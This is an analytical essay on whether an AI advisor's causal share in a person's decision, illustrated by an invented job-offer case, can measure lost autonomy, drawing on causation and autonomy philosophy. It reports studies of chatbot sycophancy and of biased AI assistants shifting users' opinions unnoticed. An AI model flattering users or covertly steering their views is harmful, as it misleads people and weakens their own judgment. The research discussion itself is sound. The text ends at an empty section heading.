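# Measuring how far a single AI advisor dominates the causes of a person's decision

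## A decision made on an AI's advice, and what counts as its causes

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends or informs while a person makes the final choice. People now commonly make decisions with one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and that people ask chatbots about topics such as job search, money, medical guidance and legal matters. Someone who takes most such questions to one system may end up deciding largely as it suggests. This raises a worry about autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own life by one's own motives and reasons. One way to make the worry testable is to ask what share of a decision's causes traces to the advisor. No field has an agreed measure of this, and a large share would not obviously be a bad sign.

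In an invented case, Dana has a job offer in another city and at first rates her readiness to accept at 40 out of 100. Her AI assistant rates the offer at 90. Her own rating rises to 80, and she accepts. She spent ten hours on the decision, including six with the assistant, two with a friend who also favored accepting, and two on the employer's website, which the assistant had summarized for her. Dana also has savings, and without them she would have refused.

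The assistant probably influenced the outcome. It is harder to say how much, because the numbers in the story (six hours in ten, forty points of movement, a rating of 90) measure different things, and there is no number for the savings, which may matter most.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Experimenters mostly treat a cause as something that, if changed in the right way, changes the effect too. Most of the difficulty is in defining "in the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys attempts to do so. The key notion is an intervention, which changes one factor from outside while leaving the others alone, so that any change that follows comes from that factor.

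The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions for a clean intervention. Suppose an experimenter tests whether the 90 influenced Dana's decision by replacing it with a 20.

- The swap alone must fix the rating. If Dana's own messages still shape the number, the experimenter has not taken control of it.
- The swap must not reach her decision by a side route. An altered message that looked like a malfunction might put her off the whole idea, whatever number it contained. (Drug trials face the same problem when patients recover because someone gave them a pill.)
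- Nothing that prompts the swap may also move Dana. An experimenter who chooses the 20 on hearing that rents in the new city have doubled breaks this condition, since Dana may hear about the rents as well.
- Other causes of the decision, such as the savings, must stay as they were, except where they change because the rating did. If Dana mentions the 20 to her friend and the friend cools on the job, that counts as part of the assistant's effect.

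Nobody can repeat Dana's week, so the question of what caused her decision depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. David Lewis based a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it. Lewis describes a cause as "something that makes a difference". Dana's acceptance causally depends on the 90 if she would not have accepted without it. Where chance plays a part, it is enough that she would have been much less likely to accept without it.

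Lewis adds that when we imagine the alternative, we should hold the past fixed up to the moment of the change. Here, that means keeping the same offer and changing only what the assistant said about it. If we instead inferred from a rating of 20 that the offer must have been poor, and that Dana would therefore have refused it, the rating would look influential even if she had never read it.

By this test, the savings count as a cause. If Dana would also have refused without the 90, then the savings and the advice each made the whole difference between accepting and refusing, and it is hard to see how to assign each a percentage. This problem is worst in formulas that divide a decision between a human and a machine.

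The friend raises a different problem, which philosophers illustrate with two assassins. One shoots and kills the dictator, and the other, seeing this, doesn't shoot but would have if the first hadn't. The first assassin's shot plainly caused the death, but the death didn't depend on it, because the second assassin would have killed the dictator anyway. Dana's friend may have been like the second assassin, saying little because the assistant had already made the case for the job, but ready to argue for it at length otherwise. In that case, removing the assistant would leave Dana's decision unchanged, even though the assistant's argument was the one that persuaded her. Lewis handles such cases by tracing a chain of events from cause to effect, each depending on the one before. In a shooting the chain includes the bullet's flight, but when a person makes a decision the intermediate steps are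 thoughts, and an investigator has far less evidence of those.

### Why agreement does not show influence

The assistant favored the job and Dana took it, but that match could have come about in several ways. She might have accepted without the assistant's advice, since her opening readiness of 40 was not a refusal, and she also heard from a friend and read about the employer before she decided. Or the offer may have been good enough that the assistant rated it highly and Dana accepted it, without either affecting the other.

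This last possibility is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together. The standard example is a barometer. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings on the storm, so the reading predicts storms well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Observing a variable's value is different from setting it, and a record of conversations and the decisions that followed them contains only observations.

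Influence can also run from the person to the advisor. Chatbots are often sycophantic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the extent of this sycophancy and its effect on choices. Their 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, such as sharing money with another player or forecasting the stock market. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning, and a random draw then determined whether they chatted with an AI before making their final choice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. If Dana's first message had sounded eager, part of the 90 could have come from the advisor repeating her own eagerness.

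In the group without a chat, people's leanings predicted their final choices, significantly in 29 of the 30 tasks. An assistant that only repeated its users' leanings would therefore agree with their decisions more often than chance without causing any of them.

The random draw let Conlon and Schwardmann separate the chat's influence from the agreement in the transcripts. Chatting moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and brought the choices of participants with opposing leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted movement in the opposite direction. Anyone judging from the transcripts, which contained more supportive arguments than opposing ones, would probably have made the same mistake. The experiment yields averages over many people and cannot identify which participants would have chosen differently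 without the chat, a limit that matters for Dana.

### Three readings of "share"

A source's causal share is the portion of a decision's causes attributed to that source. People who use the phrase could mean at least three different quantities.

**How much the decision would change if the advice changed.** In the interventionist framework, the effect of advice *a* as against advice *a′*, in circumstances *B*, is

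effect = D(set advice to *a*, in *B*) − D(set advice to *a′*, in *B*)

where D is the decision, or the readiness behind it. Dana's move from 40 to 80 is not this quantity. It compares her before and after, and the friend and the website were at work over the same period. Her effect would be the gap between the readiness she reached on hearing 90 and the readiness she would have reached on hearing, say, 20.

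The formula includes Dana's circumstances because they change how much the advice affects her choice. With her savings, she may accept if the assistant gives a 90 and refuse if it gives a 20. Without them, she refuses either way, so the advice has no effect on her choice, even though she trusts the assistant just as much. The effect also depends on what the actual advice is compared with. Advice is decisive if reversing it would have reversed the decision. Dana could refuse if the assistant reversed its advice and contradicted her friend, and accept if the assistant said nothing and left the friend unopposed. Expressing the difference as a share also requires defining the whole.

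Across many decisions, the advice's influence can be measured as the share of the variation in what people decide that it accounts for. Suppose each person's final readiness is D = 0.5A + U, where A is the assistant's rating and U is everything else, unrelated to A. The advice then accounts for 0.25 × Var(A) / Var(D) of the variance in D. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) describes this kind of fraction as a natural measure for linear systems, but proposes measuring the impact of an intervention that removes the causal link instead.

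Ten extra points from the assistant add five points to a person's readiness, however much its ratings vary. But the share of the variation in readiness that the advice accounts for does depend on how much the ratings vary. If U has a variance of 300 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the advice accounts for 25% of the variation. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it accounts for 57%. If the assistant gives every job the same 90, the advice accounts for none, so an advisor that told everyone the same thing would score zero even if everyone followed it.

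Biologists have long had this argument about genes and environment. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, begins with the widely accepted view that the two interact so closely in a single organism that it makes no sense to give either special credit, though one may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He argues that analysis of variance, the standard statistical technique, is badly suited to measuring even these population-level contributions. In another paper, he builds on the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1974 criticism of using such analyses to justify interventions. A figure of 25% or 57% would therefore describe a population of job-seekers, not the share of Dana's own decision that came from the assistant.

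**How much of the person's information passes through the advisor** is the easiest of the three to compute, since it needs only a record of where the person's time went. The economist Andrea Prat developed a measure of this kind for news, called the attention share, which he explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. A source's attention share is the hours a person gives to it divided by the hours they give to all sources, averaged over everyone. Prat imagines a country of twenty million citizens where two television channels each reach ten million people, so their ratings are identical. One channel's viewers watch nothing else, while the other's also use at least one more source. The attention shares are 50% and just under 19%. Prat considers the first channel the dangerous one, because its viewers have no other source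 that could contradict it.

Dana's assistant has an attention share of 60%, or 80% if the hours she spent on the website also count as the assistant's because its summary guided what she looked for there. Neither figure measures whether the assistant influenced her. Columbia Business School's account of Prat's work with Patrick Kennedy explains that an outlet that reached a whole electorate could sway all of it if voters were naive and none of it if they were unmovable. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) therefore defines power as the ability to induce decisions that voters would not make if reporting were unbiased, and derives only an upper bound on it from assumptions about attention and belief. That baseline, unbiased reporting, differs from the two used so far in Dana's case, which are reversed advice and no advice.

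The assistant's influence is also ambiguous because it passed on facts that the employer had written on the website. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, discuss three authors who take turns adding a section to a document. Each contributes one section, but the last has the most influence if we measure what each could have changed, because that author also handled the earlier sections. An assistant that summarizes a website is in the last author's position, since it may add almost nothing and still be able to alter everything. Someone who saw only Dana's chat log would also tend to credit the assistant with the employer's facts. Janzing and colleagues find "surprisingly little clarity" about how to define strength of influence, and conclude that several notions coexist for good reasons.

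### The proposed marker

The proposal is to estimate a single AI advisor's causal share in a person's decision, or in a run of decisions of the same kind, and to treat a share high enough to dominate the other causes as evidence that the person's autonomy has eroded.

Part of the appeal of a causal measure is that it would not depend on how Dana feels about her choice. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like AI, treats the threat to autonomy as a matter of who authors a decision, rather than whether the beliefs behind it are accurate. It describes how framing, warmth and repetition influence users who don't resist because they don't notice, and how a system slowly takes over judgments that users once made. Someone whose judgment has been displaced in this way may be entirely content, so their satisfaction and consent are poor evidence that the decision is still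 theirs.

The closest formal counterpart to the marker is the "influence coefficient" ε, which Oberman (2026) defines in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. In each round, a person acts as the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Like the marker, ε is defined by comparison with what the person would have done without the advice. But it is a parameter in a mathematical model, and no one has measured it from a real person's behavior. Oberman acknowledges that it also leaves out a third response, in which a person learns something from the advice and does something else. For example, a driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a different route altogether. Similarly, if Dana used the assistant's points about the salary to work out her own terms for moving, the advice changed what she did, but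 she neither complied with it nor ignored it.

The first question is whether anyone can measure the share, since its three readings can differ for the same decision and the first depends on events that never took place. The second is whether a high share would mean less autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no consensus definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, and practical difficulties in assessing it. Dana may have relied on the assistant because it gave her good reasons or because she had stopped looking for her own, and the share could be the same in both cases. Whether the difference matters depends on what autonomy requires, and theories of autonomy differ on that.

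## What theories of autonomy say about following another's advice

Every decision has causes outside the person who makes it, so no workable theory of autonomy can require freedom from influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every theory has to distinguish influences that undermine a person's authority over her own actions from those that merely play a part in how she governs herself. The theories disagree about where the line falls, which is easiest to see in cases like these four.

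- A patient takes whatever medicine her doctor of twenty years prescribes, because the doctor has usually been right.
- A retiree hands the choice of his investments to his sister. He could choose them himself, knows what he is giving up, and can take the job back.
- The deferential wife comes from a 1973 paper by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, counts them as less important than his when she does, and is proud to serve him.
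- An employee joined his firm wanting work that left time for his family. After ten years among colleagues who talk mostly about promotion, he wants promotion above all. He hasn't noticed the change.

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett assumes that nobody threatens the wife and that she isn't just making the best of bad options. He admits these assumptions are unrealistic, but they separate what goes on in her mind from the pressures around her.

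The doctor, the sister and the husband all have a decisive say. If a large causal share were enough to show lost autonomy, the patient, the retiree and the wife would all have lost it equally. Few people would judge the three alike, and the theories that do tend to call all of them autonomous.

### Endorsement and history

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is about free will, but later writers built theories of autonomy on it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Frankfurt argues that people exercise freedom of the will when they bring the desire they act on into line with their second-order volitions.

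Frankfurt uses drug addicts as examples. The unwilling addict takes the drug because he craves it, though he wants even more not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that this addict can say he is moved by "a force other than his own". The willing addict is glad of his craving. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Someone who enjoys relying on an advisor but couldn't stop if she wanted to would be in a similar position.

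Frankfurt later required that the identification be wholehearted. The patient and the retiree can easily meet that condition. So can the wife, whose lack of ambivalence about her role the philosopher Andrea Westlund finds remarkable. The employee also meets it if he now stands behind his ambition. None of these verdicts depends on the size of the outside influence. The unwilling addict, the standard example of someone whose will isn't free, may have had no advice from anyone.

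The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes well-known difficulties with the theory. If "identifying" with a desire means acknowledging it as part of oneself, people can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people don't identify with many traits that are plainly theirs. The theory also leads to a regress, because if a first-order desire needs a second-order one to validate it, something must validate the second-order desire too. An upbringing that distorted the first could have distorted both.

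Gerald Dworkin's version tries to deal with the second problem. *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him, and that the process of identification must meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes the constraint that nothing may influence the identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual", and argues that the two conditions together are still not enough. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin moved away from identification and defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He also denied that autonomy requires independence from others in what one chooses, so wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army doesn't by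 itself make a person less autonomous.

Under Dworkin's constraint, the kind of outside influence matters rather than the amount. The employee's colleagues could have changed his ambitions completely without interfering with his ability to question those ambitions, while a single well-timed lie might interfere with that ability a good deal.

John Christman focuses on how a desire arose. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. In his 2009 version, it is authentic if she would not feel alienated from it when reflecting critically on how it arose. Alienation here means judging the desire negatively or having negative feelings toward it. Both versions also require her to be competent to reflect.

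The employee is the case this theory was made for, and he also shows how a causal share can miss its target. Suppose he is deciding whether to take a post that rates 90 out of 100 for pay and 20 for family life. When he joined the firm, pay counted for 0.2 of his judgment and family for 0.8, so his readiness to accept would have been

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34.

Ten years of office talk have moved the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which gives

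0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69.

Nobody advises the employee on the day he decides, so an experimenter who intervened on that day's advice would find no effect. One who could remove the ten years of talk would find an effect of 35 points. Christman's test depends on how the employee would react if he learned how his priorities had shifted, not on either number. He might be appalled, or he might think that he had grown up.

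The philosopher Paul Benson objects to this test with the example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that appearance determines worth. The idea is so ingrained that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed herself absorbing it. The deferential wife may pass the test for the same reason. This is also a problem for measurement, because a thorough enough influence can remove the standpoint from which a person would have objected to it, so the test may become less sensitive as the influence grows. Defenders of historical theories reply that the reflection must itself be free of distorting factors. But everyone has had an upbringing, so they must still settle whether a deep one counts as a distortion.

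### Options, standing and power

Unlike the theories so far, which look inside the person, Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) also considers the person's circumstances. Raz requires three things for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on and no way out. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He may endorse all these choices, and no one is influencing him, but his options are too limited for an autonomous life.

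The patient and the retiree easily meet Raz's conditions, since the patient can ask for a second opinion and the retiree can take back his portfolio. The conditions also give little reason to doubt the wife's autonomy if we assume that she has other options and that nobody manipulated her. They would, however, apply to an advisor's control over which options a person sees, which a causal share might miss. If Dana's assistant had shown her only three of three hundred vacancies, it would have narrowed her options before recommending anything, even though she could then have weighed the three entirely by herself.

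People also adjust their preferences to fit the options that seem available. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the example of a fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster described this as a blind process that happens without the person noticing, and he considered the resulting preference non-autonomous. Others disagree because an adapted preference can survive a good deal of honest reflection.

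Feminist philosophers developed another group of theories, partly in response to the deferential wife. These are usually called relational theories, after Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes theories in which social relations affect autonomy causally, by building up or stunting the abilities it needs, from theories in which they are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana's theory is of the second kind. She treats autonomy as a condition of a person's life over time, in which the person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to its direction. The wife lacks this power and authority, and the retiree would also lack it if he went on to let his sister decide where he lived and whom he saw, even if he had agreed to it freely.

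Other relational theories also require an attitude toward oneself, such as self-respect or trust in one's own judgment. The wife fails this requirement too, because she counts her interests as worth less than her husband's. The patient normally meets it, since she can trust her doctor about drugs and herself about nearly everything else. She would fall short if she stopped believing she was in pain until her doctor confirmed it.

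Critics of these theories worry that if nobody can autonomously choose to live under another's command, the concept of autonomy seems to favor ways of life that the theorist already approves of. They also worry that declaring someone non-autonomous can open the way to overriding her decisions. Khader (2020) points out that appeals to intuition won't settle this, because feminist theorists' intuitions differ. Some think that a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission shows that a traditional life can be autonomous, while others think that this implication refutes any theory that has it. Marilyn Friedman holds that such a woman passes a threshold for autonomy but has less of it than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

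Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) presents a theory of freedom rather than autonomy. It holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master has that capacity. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including the deceptive shaping of what people believe. A company that could bias an assistant's recommendations whenever it liked, with no one able to detect or contest it, would therefore have this kind of power over users even before it had biased any.

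Garnett explains why this theory may count the deferential wife as autonomous. If her husband has no legal or social means of coercing her, he doesn't dominate her in Pettit's sense, even though she does what he wants.

The table gives the likely verdicts, assuming that nobody coerces any of the four and that they all accept how they live.

| What autonomy requires | Patient | Retiree | Wife | Employee | Role for the size of the influence |
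|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing one's motives | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | None |
| An acceptable history | Autonomous | Autonomous | Probably autonomous | Depends on his reaction to the history | None directly |
| Options and independence | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous if she was not manipulated | Autonomous if other work is open to him | None directly |
| Social standing and self-trust | Autonomous | Autonomous while the handover is limited | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous | Some, across the choices that matter most |
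| Freedom from unchecked power | Free if she can refuse or leave | Free while he can take control back | Free if her husband has no hold over her | Free unless someone could manipulate him at will | None |

### Whether trusting someone can be self-government

Deference means adopting a recommendation because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that deference need not be a failure of autonomy, though many people feel that it is one in itself. She starts from the fact that everyone has to trust their own faculties without independent proof that they work. A conscientious person notices that other people have the same qualities she trusts in herself, sometimes to a greater degree, so it would be inconsistent to trust only her own. On her account, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge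 that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by trying to work it out myself.

She also holds that the authority's view should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, an idea she adapts from Raz's work on political authority. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a doctor picks the better of two treatments 90% of the time and the patient 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a hundred cases they will disagree in about 34. The doctor will be right in 27 of those (0.9 × 0.3) and the patient in 7 (0.1 × 0.7). Unless the patient can recognize those 7, sometimes overruling the doctor will, on average, lead to the better treatment less often than always following the doctor would.

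Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all her other reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors and weigh what they say as evidence. Zagzebski answers that trust in an authority has to survive the person's continuing reflection, so the person can withdraw it. This seems right, but it assumes that the person will see some sign of trouble, and with some advisors she may not.

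Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), makes a different objection, which applies to moral questions even when the authority is right. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat, realizes that it raises moral issues, and instead of thinking about them asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong. Even if the friend is correct and Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she still doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why means being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the details differ. Without this understanding, Eleanor can do the right thing but can't do it for the reasons that make it right, so her action lacks a kind of moral worth. Hills doesn't object to asking for advice, provided that the person then uses it to think the question through.

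There are good replies to this. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask friends for moral help, often because they know their own interests are clouding their judgment, and that there is nothing obviously wrong with acting on the answer. David Enoch argues that if someone else is less likely to get it wrong, refusing to defer exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged, and that doing so for the sake of one's own understanding looks self-indulgent. I think these replies establish that deferring is sometimes the right thing to do. Eleanor may still have lost something by it, though, and a person who settled all such questions as she does would never acquire the abilities that Hills describes.

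Garnett instead distinguishes deferring to someone's judgment from deferring to their will. A person has what he calls a disposition of practical deference if she treats another's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. The patient doesn't have this disposition. Garnett imagines reading an open email in which his doctor reveals that she prescribed medicine X out of spite and thinks Y is best for his condition. Someone who was deferring to her expertise would now take Y. The wife would go on doing what her husband wanted, because his wanting it was always her reason. Garnett compares her to a robbery victim, who also has a strong reason to do whatever the robber demands. In both cases another person rules, even though the wife's reason comes from within her.

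This lets Garnett hold two views that had seemed to conflict: that the wife's choice to live deferentially can be fully autonomous, and that the life she chooses contains less autonomy. The retiree differs from her because he relies on his sister's judgment about investments and would stop if he learned that she was choosing funds to suit herself. Similarly, if Dana would have discarded the 90 on learning that the employer had paid for it, she was relying on the assistant's judgment. Garnett allows that deference to judgment can also undermine autonomy, but he leaves those cases to theories of testimony.

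### Applying the theories to AI advice

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) found that policy documents on AI call for protecting autonomy but use the term in different senses. She sorts the concerns into two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. Manipulation and adapted preferences threaten it. Agency requires that the person can act on those beliefs, values and reasons and has meaningful options. One threat she lists to agency is a loss of competence, which might follow if people routinely hand decisions to AI systems.

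Drawing on Christman, she argues that observing what users do can't establish whether a system is manipulative, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure autonomy from behavior alone. She says researchers need to test whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect critically on them. Satisfaction isn't enough, since Dana might be pleased with her new job and still object on learning how the assistant had arrived at its 90. But this test has Benson's problem too, because an influence that had also changed Dana's standards could secure her endorsement.

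*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines autonomy within particular areas of skill, such as diagnosis or financial advice. A person can lose autonomy in one area while keeping it in others. The paper divides autonomy within an area into competence, the ability to make informed judgments there, and authenticity, which concerns whether the values behind those judgments are the person's own.

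The immediate threat to competence is that AI systems rarely give a sign when they are failing. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognize when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan, but an AI system can be wildly wrong while reporting high confidence. Its users therefore can't tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think, so they trust it too much or too little. This is the weak point in Zagzebski's defense of deference as applied to AI. A patient can withdraw trust from a doctor who starts making strange remarks, but a user whose AI system sounds equally fluent whether it is right or wrong has much less evidence for deciding when to withdraw trust.

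Over time, skills may also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do their tasks unaided. They also cite auditors who had worked mainly with support systems and were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues of similar experience. In another study, students wrote better feedback on each other's work when they had AI prompts, and did markedly worse once the prompts were removed. This shows that the students depended on the tool, but not that they lost a skill, since the study didn't follow them over the long term.

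Buijsman and colleagues think it may be unproblematic for a programmer to lose the ability to write certain code alone if they produce better software with an assistant. They are much more worried about people losing control over their values or the ability to make decisions.

On one account, a change in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her central commitments. Its proponents cite two experiments in which influence outlasted the advice or escaped notice. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave some participants biased AI help in classifying medical images. Those participants kept making more errors than the others in a second round, after the help had ended. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people use a writing assistant that favored one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Users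 tended to write what the assistant favored and to report similar opinions afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

These experiments show that an AI system can shift people's judgments without their realizing it. But the experiments are short, and an error in classifying images isn't a change in what someone cares about. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating a drift in values over years, like an employee's. They expect such a drift, if it happens, to be harder to repair than a lost skill. Removing the system may be enough to restore the skill, but a person whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

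Some pressure to follow advice comes from the institution around the advisor. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients asking for opioids might be addicted, can misread painkillers bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labeled overprescribers and losing their licenses. A doctor could recognize such a mistake and still follow the advice, with all her skills and values intact. Raz, Oshana and Pettit would each point to something in her situation that a test of her reflective endorsement might miss.

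### When a high share would be evidence

Oshana's theory best supports the proposed marker. If one advisor settled most of the important choices in a person's life, that would be some evidence that the person no longer had authority over those choices. But the share would have to be measured over choices that matter, and it would not show whether the person could overrule the advisor at will. Under theories that require self-trust or competence, a high share can serve as a warning sign, to be followed by a more direct test, such as how well the person decides when the advisor is unavailable. The direct test is needed because two people could follow an assistant equally often and differ greatly in how well they decide without it.

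For Frankfurt and Dworkin, an advisor's causal share in a decision does not in itself affect whether the person is autonomous. Christman's theory gives the share at most an indirect role, as a reason to examine how a person came to want what she wants. Zagzebski's argument goes further and implies that a high share can result from good self-government. The patient who overrules her doctor in all 34 disagreements lowers the doctor's causal share and gets worse treatment, but on Zagzebski's view she does not become more autonomous.

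Under other theories, there would be cause for concern even when the advisor's share of the causes is low. Pettit objects to power even when nobody has used it yet. Garnett's practical deference is a disposition, so the wife would still have it in a year when her husband wanted nothing. The employee decided on his new post without any advice, so finding what his colleagues contributed would require tracing his wish for promotion back to its source. Some philosophers have tried to do this for people whose motives someone else has deliberately implanted.

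## Finding the source of a manipulated person's action

Philosophers who discuss implanted motives are usually arguing about free will rather than autonomy. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people can act freely and deserve blame even if determinism is true, provided their actions come from their own minds in the right way. A well-known argument against them starts with a manipulated murderer and removes the manipulation in stages. One reply to this argument defines what makes one cause of an action its source, which makes it the closest thing in philosophy to the proposed marker.

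### Pereboom's four cases

In Derk Pereboom's argument, Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) describes the four versions of this case.

- In Case 1, neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain remotely press a button just before he starts deliberating. He reasons more selfishly as a result, which guarantees that he will decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
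- In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't control him directly.
- In Case 3, a strict upbringing at home and in his community gave him the same habit.
- In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

In each case, Plum meets the conditions for free action that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and can grasp moral ones. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, then asks what difference could make him responsible in Case 2, 3, or 4. He finds none, and concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He argues that causes beyond Plum's control determine the decision in all four cases.

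Michael McKenna uses "hard-line" for the reply that even the manipulated Plum is responsible, and "soft-line" for the reply that there is a relevant difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer gives a soft-line reply. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, because only direct manipulation prevents the mechanism behind Plum's decision from being his own. McKenna doubts that soft-line replies can keep working, since an opponent can usually rewrite the manipulation to include whatever was supposedly missing.

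### How Deery and Nahmias define a source

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered a soft-line reply that they meant to be lasting. They used Alfred Mele's paired cases of Bernie and Ernie. Bernie, an ordinary man in a deterministic world, finds a wallet, thinks it over and keeps the money. Ernie lives a life exactly like Bernie's and does the same, but a goddess assembled the fertilized egg he grew from so that he would keep the money thirty years later.

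Deery and Nahmias identify causes by asking what would happen if we intervened. If we changed Ernie's decision, the owner would get the wallet back, so his decision is a cause of the theft. The same is true of Bernie's decision in the other case. The goddess's decision is also a cause of Ernie's theft, because she could have made a different egg. Since both men's decisions are causes, Deery and Nahmias ask which cause the theft depends on most robustly. They call this robustness "invariance", which is how well a dependence holds up as other things change.

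Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, quote the definition and give names to its two conditions. Suppose X and W are both causes of an outcome Y. X has the stronger invariance relation to Y if and only if it meets both conditions:

- Reliability: with the background conditions held fixed, X predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than W does under interventions on W.
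- Stability: X predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes to the background conditions than W does.

The causal source of Y is the prior cause with the strongest such relation to it. If two causes tie, the action has two sources.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, illustrate reliability with a world-class darts player. Whether she decides to aim for the bullseye or the triple twenty, her decision is a good guide to where the dart lands, unlike a beginner's. To illustrate stability, they borrow Marius Usher's example of a shot to the heart, which would kill under many conditions where a shot to the leg would not, such as when medical help is nearby.

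Bernie would keep the money whether it was raining or snowing and whether the wallet was black or brown, though he would stop if a police officer suddenly appeared. No event in the distant past predicts the theft nearly as well as his psychology does, because such an event would have had different consequences if conditions had been slightly different. Bernie's psychology is therefore the source of the theft.

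Deery and Nahmias imagine that just after the manipulated man decides to keep the money, his sister texts to say that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet. His decision couldn't allow for a message he hadn't yet received, but the goddess would have foreseen it and designed him differently. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, suggests that she would have had him switch off his phone earlier in the day. The two decisions are equally reliable, but hers is more stable because it predicts the theft under conditions where his does not. The definition strictly requires her decision to do better on both measures, but Deery and Nahmias let stability break the tie and count the goddess as the source.

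They hold that an agent is fully free and responsible only if the source of the action lies in the agent's own psychology. They leave open whether a manipulated person has no responsibility or just less of it. By this test, the neuroscientists are the source of the murder in Cases 1 and 2, because they can guarantee it, and Plum is the source in Case 4. Case 3 is less clear, because it is hard to see how a community could guarantee anything so specific.

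Pereboom thinks that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had come into existence by chance had manipulated him. Deery and Nahmias accept that Plum could be responsible in that case. Such a machine wouldn't keep producing the murder as conditions varied, so Plum would be the source of his action.

### When reliability and stability conflict

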